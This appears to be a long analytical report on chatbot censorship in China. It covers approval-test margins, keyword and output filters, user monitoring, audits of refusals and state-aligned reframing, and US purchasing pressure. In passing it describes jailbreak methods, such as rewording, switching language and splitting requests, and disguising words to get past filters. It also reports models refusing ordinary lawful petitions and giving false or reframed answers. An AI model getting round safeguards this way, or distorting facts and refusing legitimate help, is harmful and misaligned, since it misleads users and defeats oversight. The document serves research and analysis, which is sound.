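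If testers ask a model 1,000 questions and judge 900 of the answers acceptable, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. The model's true rate therefore probably lies between 88.1% and 91.9%. A model with a true rate of 89%, which should fail, would reach 90% by luck about one time in six. The refusal tests are a little less precise, with a margin of about 2.5 points for a score of 95% on 300 questions.

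This calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample from a very large pool. If the pool is a bank of only 2,000 questions, the margin falls to about 1.3 points, because the testers have asked half of them. But the result then applies only to the bank, which is not a random sample of what people ask.

Chance errors of one or two points matter less than the forbidden answers that a score of exactly 90% would permit. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts produce at least one forbidden answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the company reduces that rate to 2%, far below the 10% that the standard allows, ten attempts still produce at least one 18% of the time. With a 2% rate, a service that received a million such questions a day would give 20,000 forbidden answers a day.

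Repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer are not independent in practice. A model may always give forbidden answers to certain questions and never to others. If it always gives them to 10% of questions, someone who picks a question at random and asks it ten times has a 10% chance of getting a forbidden answer, compared with 65% if the attempts were independent. Attempts within a conversation also affect each other because the model's input includes its earlier replies, so one refusal can make another more likely.

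Persistent users can also do better than the calculation suggests. They can reword a question after a refusal, try another language or break the request into harmless-looking parts. Once someone finds a wording that works, others can copy it and may succeed at the first attempt. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Woo that Chinese chatbots can be easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their restrictions) than American ones when the user writes in English. Sheehan was talking about dangerous information, so the comparison may not hold for political questions.

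Most users are not trying to get around a chatbot's restrictions. The test banks consist largely of provocative questions, whereas people mostly ask chatbots for help with ordinary matters, so forbidden answers will make up much less than 10% of all replies. A state can tolerate a few determined users, as it can with VPNs, but neither the pass mark nor the margin of error measures how many there are.

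### Training on the test questions

A sample is a fair guide to a model's behaviour only if the developer has not trained the model on the sampled questions, so developers normally keep test questions out of the training data. The Chinese standard, however, lists a safety measure that companies may adopt in which they build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. The standard does not require companies to keep these questions separate from those used for the final score.

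A company could therefore write the questions, train the model to answer them and report an excellent result that is little evidence of how the model would answer other questions. Kutasov and colleagues had the same problem when they trained Claude on close imitations of their test dilemmas.

Training a model on the test questions makes more sense for the state than it would in a scientific experiment, because the CAC wants well-behaved models more than it wants an accurate measurement. A company that has to collect thousands of questions its model might fail, and correct the failures, will probably end up with a more obedient model, even if the final score overstates how obedient it is. The monthly updates to the questions make the score more reliable, provided that the company tests the model on the new questions before training on them.

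The official test is a better check because the company has not written the questions. It remains a good check only while the questions are unfamiliar, and the agencies have a commercial interest in making them familiar. Officials could counter this by changing the questions often and by setting tasks such as essays and translations, which are harder to prepare for than direct questions. The Fudan list suggests that at least some Chinese testers already know this.

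### Monitoring after release

A test before release does not have to catch every fault if checks continue afterwards. The standard requires companies to evaluate their models regularly, correct faults with further training, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and accept complaints from the public. These checks can find rare faults that sampling would probably miss. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 questions has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, but it will occur about 100 times in a million real conversations. The company can then retrain the model, whereas L'Estrange could not alter a book that people had already taken home.

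A fault that testing missed can be corrected after release only if someone notices it. A user who wanted a forbidden answer and got it has no reason to complain. The company can search its stored conversations, but software that failed to recognise a forbidden answer during the test may fail again. The company also has to report illegal content that its own model produced, which discourages a thorough search, although it risks worse trouble if an official finds the answer first.

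Updates cause a further difficulty, because a new version may behave differently from the one that officials questioned. The standard calls for in-house assessments after important updates. In September and October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China listed 133 newly filed services and only one change to an existing filing. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that. Some may file a new version as a new service, but many updates probably reach the public after only the company's own assessment. This rapid turnover of models is one reason for CSET's doubt about enforcement.

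Woo reports that in one three-month enforcement campaign, the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful. Most of this was probably text, pictures and videos that people had posted online, since officials cannot take back a private reply that a user has already read. The figure is therefore evidence of action against published material, but little evidence of how often approved chatbots break the rules in conversation. New rules also require companies to label AI-generated content and make it traceable, which will help the authorities find whoever spreads it.

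Officials also have reasons to be lenient. People familiar with the government's thinking told Woo that it fears too much regulation would stifle innovation and leave China in the second tier of the AI race. In the Interim Measures, the government also promises "equal emphasis on development and security". The standard allows unacceptable content in up to one in ten test answers, so a regulator that suspended every chatbot that gave a forbidden answer would have to suspend a great many.

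## Control through output filters and monitoring of users

A chatbot can pass China's approval test and still give unacceptable answers to one in ten test questions. Companies therefore also check what users type and what the model replies in real time. These checks can block forbidden answers and record who tried to get them.

### One question on its way through the filters

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots, including one as basic as "Who is the leader of China?", for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked each question five times in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the data passing between the companies' servers and the researchers' browser, so they could read text that a chatbot had sent but the screen no longer showed.

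The input check runs before the model writes anything. Its keyword list can include combinations of words as well as single words. If the check also uses a classifier, the company decides how suspicious a prompt must look before the service blocks it. Kimi blocked the question about China's leader at this stage when it was written in simplified characters, but not in traditional ones.

Input checks are good at catching names, dates and code words that the censors already know. Four of the five chatbots blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both Chinese scripts. May has 31 days, so "May 35th" is code for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen killings. These four chatbots blocked the same prompts on every attempt, and every blocked prompt contained a word or combination that triggered the block by itself. Both results suggest that the chatbots check prompts against a fixed list. Such a list misses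 new code words and innocent questions that lead the model to a forbidden subject.

If the prompt passes, the chatbot may search the web, which brings in material that its developer did not choose. In these tests, the results included pages from Wikipedia and The New York Times, which the Great Firewall blocks. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu's chatbot sometimes stopped after the search, before writing any of an answer, but they had already sent the links to the user's computer, even if the screen did not show them.

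An output check examines the answer while the model is writing it. Chatbots usually display the text piece by piece, because holding the answer back until the check was complete would make users wait. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in English who led China, it correctly named Xi Jinping, and then a content warning replaced the answer. DeepSeek removed its answer to this question on at least four of the five attempts in every language. For Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates. The list vanished as the letters "Liu" appeared, apparently the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Peace Prize in 2010.

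An output check can catch forbidden content in the answer to an innocent question, but whether it does depends on how the model words that answer. Counting each chatbot separately, Ablove and colleagues found 349 prompts whose answers disappeared at least once, but only 29 whose answers disappeared on all five attempts. DeepSeek and Qwen had typically sent almost the whole answer before the filter acted, so a quick reader might have seen much of it.

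A sensitive answer can also get through every check. Qin Gang lost his post as China's foreign minister in 2023, after a month's unexplained absence from public view. When the researchers asked Qwen why in simplified characters, one of its five answers described a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair, and Qwen's filters let them through, although the same filters had blocked the name of China's leader.

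| Chatbot | Prompts blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's chatbot | 186 (78%) | Output |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input |

These percentages would be far lower for ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship. The count leaves out refusals written by the model itself, so Doubao's low figure does not show that it is the freest of the five. The filters were easy to get round, and the researchers eventually got an answer to every blocked question by disguising words or giving the model extra instructions. All five companies have changed their services since the tests.

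### What the Chinese standard requires of a service

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 recommends a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated at least once a week. In CSET's translation, the library should have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight breaches of socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides what most of the list covers. The numbers appear in an appendix marked "for reference", while the main text requires companies to check users' input with keywords, classifiers or other means.

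Weekly updates to word lists matter because a harmless phrase can become sensitive overnight. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a case from September 2025, when a microphone at a military parade picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media users began to discuss "150 years old", and the authorities soon suppressed the subject. One person reported that a private joke about immortality, sent to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat, never arrived.

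The standard also requires companies to announce that they will suspend users who enter forbidden content several times in a row or too often in one day, but it lets each company set the limits. In July 2024, before the standard existed, a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Language Log gave the limits as three improper questions in a row or five in a day. A filter alone makes forbidden content harder to get, but the threat of suspension also makes curious users afraid to ask, since they could lose a tool they need for work.

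False alarms make such a penalty risky. Suppose that 1% of prompts are forbidden, and that a filter flags 95% of these and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it would flag 9,500 forbidden ones and 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of the flagged prompts would be harmless. Penalizing users only after several violations protects most of them from a single error. It does less for a history student who asks about Xi's speeches all afternoon, because the same name may trigger the filter every time.

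The standard gives a company's monitoring staff the duties of following national policy and analysing complaints, but does not expressly require them to read conversations.

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, its answers need not pass through the company's servers, so the standard requires the provider to put a filter on the device. The filter must check the model's output against a keyword list, keep logs and download new keywords when the device goes online. The logs must be available by upload to the provider or by export from the device. A person who goes offline avoids immediate monitoring but still leaves a record. These duties apply only to companies that provide a service, not to people who run a downloaded open-weight model themselves.

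### Language models as censors

A keyword filter cannot distinguish praise of Xi Jinping from insults or neutral questions about him, so Chinese websites have relied on human censors for finer judgements. A language model can do some of this work because it takes the surrounding text into account. It also follows written instructions, so a censor can change its task by rewriting a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of new training examples.

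In 2025 a leaked dataset gave a rare look at such instructions. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server, and China Media Project (2025) analysed a small part. According to Global Voices, the dataset takes up 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 items. Each article comes with the same prompt, an instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The stated purpose is to select material for "public opinion monitoring services", an industry that warns Chinese officials and companies about trouble online.

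Most of the categories are ordinary ones, such as sport and culture. The three with the highest priority are military matters, social developments and current affairs, and the only specific example in the list is Taiwan's political situation. "Social developments" include emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods. One of the articles advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. A keyword list might miss such a text if it contained no forbidden name, but a language model could recognise the subject. When China Media Project gave the prompt and an article to Baidu's Ernie Bot, the model returned a category in a format that other software could process.

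Nobody has established who made the dataset. The server had links to Baidu, but China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from the company or determine whether a regulator had ordered the categories. It is unclear what happened to an article after the model sorted it. Under the prompt, the model identifies an article's subject but does not decide whether to delete it, and the articles are news and commentary rather than conversations with chatbots. The leak is good evidence that someone was preparing language models to monitor public opinion in China, but much weaker evidence about how chatbot companies filter their users.

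AI has already made censorship cheaper for individual companies. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Baidu and Tencent sell moderation software to smaller firms, which no longer have to build their own. In Baidu's system, a model sorts the material, and human reviewers handle satire, coded language and other doubtful cases. Their decisions then become training data for the model. Job advertisements from 2025 most often offered reviewers 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about US$420 to US$840) and still asked for "political acumen". Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, points out that the total saving is unknown because the state still pays for so much human supervision.

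Repression can also leave the censor's models with fewer examples of open dissent to learn from because, as Law explains, people who fear punishment censor themselves or write in code. When people in China protested against Covid restrictions with blank sheets of paper, there were no words to filter. Chatbots may partly solve this problem for the state, because people ask them things they would never post in public.

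### What conversation records add

Chatbot users leave a written record of what interests them each time they ask a question, whereas people who secretly read banned books or listened to foreign stations usually left none.

Registration for a Chinese chatbot often makes this record traceable to a real person. Ablove and colleagues found that many of these chatbots require a code sent to a mobile phone and accept numbers from only a few countries. Mainland Chinese numbers are linked to identity cards. Four of the five chatbots also sent usage data to servers in China, sometimes including user identifiers or internet addresses. Companies need such data to run a service, so the transfer does not show that officials read it.

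Chinese law gives the authorities several ways to obtain records. The Cybersecurity Law requires online services to verify users' identities, assist the police and state security agencies, and keep network logs for at least six months, though these logs need not include the text of conversations. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI forbid companies to keep or share identifiable user input unlawfully, but require them to save the relevant records and report the matter when they discover that someone is using their chatbot for illegal activity. Under the national standard, users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, for example within four clicks, but doing so does not switch off the input check.

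It is harder to establish what Chinese companies hand over to the authorities. According to Ryan and colleagues, Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Those cases arose from its content-moderation tools, which focus on fraud and cybercrime, so they are not evidence that the police obtained chatbot conversations, but they do show that a company can routinely pass what its filters find to the police.

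Courts in the United States have already ordered access to chatbot records. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In a criminal case made public in October 2025, federal investigators used a warrant to get the account details of a ChatGPT user suspected of running child-abuse websites. Their request was based on ChatGPT prompts that the suspect had quoted to an undercover agent.

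American companies also examine conversations on their own initiative. OpenAI announced in 2025 that human reviewers may look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that it may inform the police. According to Global Voices, the company has reported that people in China used its models to monitor social media comments critical of China. OpenAI almost certainly had to examine what those users typed to discover this.

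The main legal difference is who must approve a demand. American police generally need a judge's warrant for the content of private messages, and a company can challenge an order in court. Chinese police can usually approve their own requests for evidence. American cases also become public through court files, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to which country's authorities make more demands.

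### Inspecting conversations with companion chatbots

Some chatbots play a friend, a lover or a dead relative, and users tell them things they would not tell a search engine. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published rules for such services, effective 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the Ministry of Public Security among the five. According to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, the rules cover "sustained emotional interaction" but not customer service, work assistance, education or research.

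The stated aim is to protect users, especially children and old people, from emotional dependence. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI rather than real people. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) adds that companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, or manipulate any user into unreasonable decisions. The government also has broader aims. Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) mentions national security and the public interest alongside citizens' rights.

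Providers must detect signs of dependence and emotional distress, and intervene in a crisis. They must also remind people about overuse. Xinhua describes a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, but Sixth Tone describes one every two hours for users who seem addicted. While a timer can measure hours of use, software that detects distress has to examine what the person says, probably over many conversations. A law professor told Xinhua that in serious cases the system could alert contacts the user has chosen.

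Monitoring users to protect them also puts their privacy at risk. A system that can find a user who is desperate after losing a home could, with different instructions, find one who blames local officials for the loss. As safeguards, the rules require companies to encrypt conversations, limit access to them and let users copy or delete them. Companies may not train models on sensitive personal data from companion chats, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also may not share conversations with third parties without consent, "unless otherwise required by law". That exception could allow the police to demand conversations, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

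Several large companies withdrew their companions instead of adapting them. Tencent removed the feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Qwen's humanlike characters were set to end on 10 July and Doubao's on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments", so the evidence linking it to the rules is mainly the timing. Users protested at losing their chat histories, although Doubao gave them three months to move their data to a sister app. Sixth Tone reports that many users went to other companion apps, some of which then began to require identity verification.

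## What audits of Chinese models find

Training, official testing and filters all affect a model's replies, and users see only the combined result. Researchers measure that result with audits, in which they ask a model many prepared questions and count the refusals, evasions and false statements. An audit can establish that Chinese models treat politics differently from other models, but it is much weaker evidence of which of the three is responsible.

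### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek), and five were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. Every question began "Please tell me about" and named a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and pages of Chinese Wikipedia that the government had individually blocked. Because answers vary by chance, Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, except for Ernie Bot, which they could not question as often.

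When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other models refused more than 2.8%. BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues, such as those involving Uyghurs and Tibetans. Pan and Xu found few refusals of questions about China's leaders and policies, but they tested the models through the companies' interfaces for programmers. Public chatbots may behave differently, and some refuse every question about Xi Jinping.

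Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models' high refusal rates could have a cause other than censorship, such as weaker technology or customers who prefer short answers. They marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive. These covered matters that the government allows people to discuss or describes in its own publicity, such as Mao Zedong, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu chose them by judgement, then confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on them. A generally weak model should have struggled with these questions too, but the Chinese models refused them much less often than the full set and answered them at about the same length as every other model except GPT-4o.

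A model can also answer a question but leave out the key facts. Pan and Xu counted such answers as completely inaccurate. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% of those from OpenAI's models.

The false answers were of three kinds. In refutation, the model disputes the question's premise. One Chinese model replied that no official information in China showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. When Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, asked Ernie why the Communist Party suppresses dissent, the model denied that it does. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. One reply about internet censorship said that the government manages the web "in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall.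 In fabrication, the model makes something up. One model called the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

The answer about Liu may not have been deliberate. Language models often invent details about people who rarely appear in their training text, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish such mistakes from censorship. Their study also compares existing models that differ in many ways, so it cannot prove that Chinese regulation caused the gap.

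The models in the study date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones show a similar gap. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often models complied with requests built around particular claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests when the claims were harmless, but only 18% when they were accurate criticisms of China, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China to its model Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests based on the criticisms of China than with those based on harmless claims.

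### Moving a request from China to another country

A model that refuses political questions may be cautious about everything. To test for specifically political caution, Liu and colleagues first compared how often models refused two kinds of harmful request: requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election or staging a coup, and requests involving crimes of similar severity, such as hacking. Four American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the others. Four Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the others.

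The Chinese models refused both political and other requests more often than the other four models, and the gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests. This difference could easily be due to chance, since about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce one at least as large (p = 0.243). It also disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the American models that refused the fewest political requests. There is therefore not enough evidence here to conclude that Chinese models as a group are especially prone to refuse political requests, beyond refusing more in general.

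The team got a much clearer result by changing only the place in a request. They wrote 72 requests in the voice of "an ordinary citizen" who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful, such as a petition, a strike or an essay about the minimum wage. Each request had three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of two cities and the government. Half the requests were for help organising other people, and half were for help expressing the writer's own opinion.

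| Share of English requests refused | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| About a foreign country | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| About an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| To organise other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| To express an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The invented places show that the Chinese models were not reacting to place names in general. When asked about a petition concerning a Canadian city, Kimi offered a practical plan for organising it. When the same request named Chinese cities, Kimi declined and said that citizens may express their opinions in accordance with the law. Language models classified most of the replies as refusals or non-refusals, but people who checked 480 replies found almost the same gap in refusals between China and foreign countries.

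The American models were also more cautious about China, though they refused far less overall. No Chinese official had to approve them, so their caution must have another source. Perhaps they had learned that political organising in China is dangerous for the user.

The results depend heavily on language. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and about foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18. This was partly because the models deflected more, often by heavily qualifying their help. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and only 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, about half the gap in English. An audit that counts only open refusals will therefore miss much of what Chinese users experience.

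### Organising and criticism

The human censors studied by King and colleagues deleted posts about collective action but left most criticism alone. The requests for help with organising and with expressing an opinion tested whether chatbots make the same distinction. One request was for help recruiting residents of Guangzhou and Wuhan to strike over a policy at the same hour. Its counterpart was for help researching a newspaper piece about that policy, a task that involved no one else.

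To some extent the Chinese models do distinguish between expressing an opinion and organising. When requests supported the government, they refused 23.6% of those seeking help with an opinion and 53.7% of those seeking help with organising. When requests opposed it, they refused 41.7% and 65.7%. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 15 for opposing the government. A model trained only to protect the government's reputation would have no reason to refuse help with a rally in favour of its pension reform, but a state that fears any crowd it has not assembled itself would have reason to want that request refused.

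The Chinese models were much less likely to refuse requests to organise non-political activities. For activities such as book drives and tree planting, they refused organising requests only 8 percentage points more often than requests to write about the same activity. This comparison is weak because there were only 12 of these control requests.

The averages hide large differences between companies. Doubao refused organising requests 49 percentage points more often than opinion requests, Qwen 42 points and Kimi 19. DeepSeek made no such distinction and refused 90.3% of all requests about China, which looks more like general avoidance of Chinese politics than an effort to prevent collective action.

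American models also refused organising requests more often than opinion requests, by 14.5 percentage points. The organisers' side mattered more for these models. Organising added about 7 points to their refusal rate when the organisers supported the government and about 22 when they opposed it.

Most of the Chinese models' refusals in English gave way to rewording.

### From refusal to reframing

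Models can also describe a sensitive subject in the government's terms instead of refusing to discuss it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. In most of the tests, the researchers asked a model, in Chinese or English, to describe an image related to a subject such as Xinjiang, Taiwan or the 1989 protests. They collected 21,708 answers and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each one advanced the official account at the expense of the documented facts.

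One such answer described a column of tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Others called a detention centre in Xinjiang a vocational training centre, and the flag of the Republic of China the flag of "Taiwan Province". The Chinese models reframed the picture in 12.9% of their answers, and the two non-Chinese models in 4.0%. Most of the difference came from sensitive pictures. On less sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao, both groups reframed the picture in less than 4% of answers.

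Four of the Chinese models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Answers that reframed the subject | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Anyone who audited only refusals would have concluded that Qwen had become more open. When Yang and colleagues searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, they found 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the reframed answers. Reframing is also harder for users to notice. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, much as they once did when they saw cartoon police officers on deleted web pages, but a fluent description of a parade gives them no reason to look further.

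The trend is less certain than the table suggests. Four numbers in random order will steadily rise or steadily fall one time in twelve (p = 0.083). The newer models are also somewhat larger, and Qwen3.5 has a different design. Part of the increase might come from better recognition of the pictures, because a model cannot give the official account of an event it has not recognised. The newer models also wrote answers about four times as long, which gave them more room for official phrases. So Alibaba may have changed its training less than the increase suggests.

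The judging is also uncertain, because even three human experts often disagreed about which answers were reframed. Compared with the experts' majority verdict on 200 answers, Claude, one of the two AI judges, rarely flagged an answer wrongly but missed more than half of the reframed ones, so the true rates are probably higher. The other judge, GPT-5.5, found a smaller gap between the Chinese and other models.

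Tests that use pictures may also understate the problem in ordinary chat. When Yang and colleagues named a subject in words without showing a picture, the nine models together reframed 36.5% of their answers and refused to give another 25%.

### Taiwan and the spread to other countries

Chinese models come closest to a single official line when asked about Taiwan. All six Chinese models failed Ko's benchmark of ten questions, each asked in Chinese and English. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages. Qwen's service returned an error message instead of an answer to some questions, including "When is Taiwan's National Day?", which suggests a filter in front of the model.

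To pass the benchmark, a model had to answer every question acceptably in both Chinese and English, and only GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini did. The Chinese model MiniMax M2 scored five out of ten in Chinese and six in English, the same as Grok 3 and better than the French model Mistral Large 3. A developer's nationality is therefore an imperfect guide to how a model will perform, even on this subject.

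DeepSeek Chat gave five acceptable answers in Chinese but one in English. Ko suggests that Chinese companies may have tuned their models' English answers to spread propaganda abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The evidence is thin. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi did worse in English by one question each, and MiniMax did better. Four of DeepSeek's answers were acceptable in Chinese but not in English, and none were the reverse, a split that would occur by chance one time in eight. The Chinese questions were also written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have drawn out more Taiwanese views than simplified characters would.

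Larger tests, by contrast, have found that Chinese models follow official positions more closely in Chinese than in English. CAISI, a centre within the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models, reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On the ten most sensitive topics, China's official positions displaced a substantial part of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin.

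Most of these questions had nothing to do with China. When CEIAS asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi's answer began with Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its "community with a shared future for mankind". The topic mattered more than the country. Questions about political opposition or human rights drew such answers for China's friends and rivals alike, while questions about geography and education did not. The exception was Taiwan, where Qwen's answer even to a question about food included the claim that the island was an inalienable part of China. Official positions dominated 81% of the English answers about Taiwan.

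This does not necessarily contradict the finding that Chinese models help far more readily with petitions in foreign cities. Liu and colleagues counted refusals to do a task, whereas CEIAS counted official statements in answers to questions, and a model can do one often and the other rarely. Results also differed between companies: in English, GLM-5 gave official statements in answer to only 8% of the ten most sensitive questions, and Kimi to 41%. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and reached the models through an outside service that may add its own instructions, so the exact percentages may not apply to the companies' own chatbots.

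### What the ruler no longer hears

Human censors may have left so much criticism online partly because the leadership could learn from it about grievances that local officials would rather hide. The Chinese models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests for help with criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a model still restricts criticism but loses the information that made selective censorship valuable, which makes it less useful to rulers than human censors were.

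The problem is probably greater for China than the 42% suggests, because that average includes requests about foreign and invented places. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests about China, and half of those requests were for help with an opinion. Even if the models refused every organising request about China, they must have refused at least 72% of the opinion requests to reach 86.1% overall. Some of these opinions supported the government, so the models also refused to help express support for it.

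The models refused although they could usually tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as not involving organisation. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about organising in China. The companies could therefore train their models to be more selective, but they have little reason to, because they suffer the consequences when a model helps with a forbidden essay, whereas unheard grievances harm the government.

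The government could recover some of the information from stored conversations, since a refused question still leaves a record. But a private company holds that record, and officials have to ask for it and know what to look for. A public post can reach a journalist or a higher official without anyone searching for it. But a refusal differs from a deletion, because the user can still write the complaint without help and post it elsewhere. How much information the state loses will depend on how many people come to rely on chatbots to word their complaints, which nobody has yet measured.

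### Explanations the audits cannot separate

Fear of regulators is the most obvious explanation for the behaviour of Chinese models. ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and the version Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM has academic origins, and its developers may have had other priorities. Fear would also explain why the models refuse harmless criticism, which would be a case of collateral censorship.

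The training text may produce some of the same behaviour without any decision by a company, because it contains a lot of state media and little about events the state has censored. All nine models in the picture study, including the two non-Chinese ones, reframed more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu reply that the language of the question changed refusal rates much less than the origin of the model did. This shows that Chinese-language text is not the whole explanation, but English text may also play a part, since a Chinese developer may select it differently from an American one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are stronger evidence against a purely textual explanation, because they share their pretraining but differ greatly in how much they censor.

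Ordinary safety training could also affect how models respond to political requests. A model trained to refuse help with riots may become less likely to help with peaceful strikes too, which would fit the American models' reluctance to help organise protests. Such training is a weaker explanation for why a model would treat a strike in Guangzhou as so much less acceptable than the same strike in Lyon.

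Some developers may avoid politics for commercial reasons, because their customers want a chatbot for work and would rather it stayed away from controversy. The 30 less sensitive questions make general technical weakness an unlikely explanation for the refusals, but they cannot rule out this commercial one, since a company with such customers would also answer questions about Mao and refuse those about the Tiananmen protests.

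These causes can all operate at once, and their relative importance may differ between companies. To separate their effects, researchers would have to test copies of one model from before and after each stage of training, and preferably from before and after a change in the rules. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues could do this, because they had only finished models to test.

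## Control through purchasing and official pressure

The United States cannot copy China's approval test, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and American courts almost never let officials require speakers to get permission before publishing something lawful. But the government buys chatbots, and officials can investigate the companies that make them. A company that fears losing a contract, or spending years answering an investigator's questions, may change its model even though no law requires it to.

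### From executive order to contract clause

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

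That exception lets a company satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing its model's slant, for example by showing the buyer the system prompt. In this respect, the order is closer to a labelling rule than to a ban. But DEI is the only dogma it names, so the administration almost certainly had that slant in mind.

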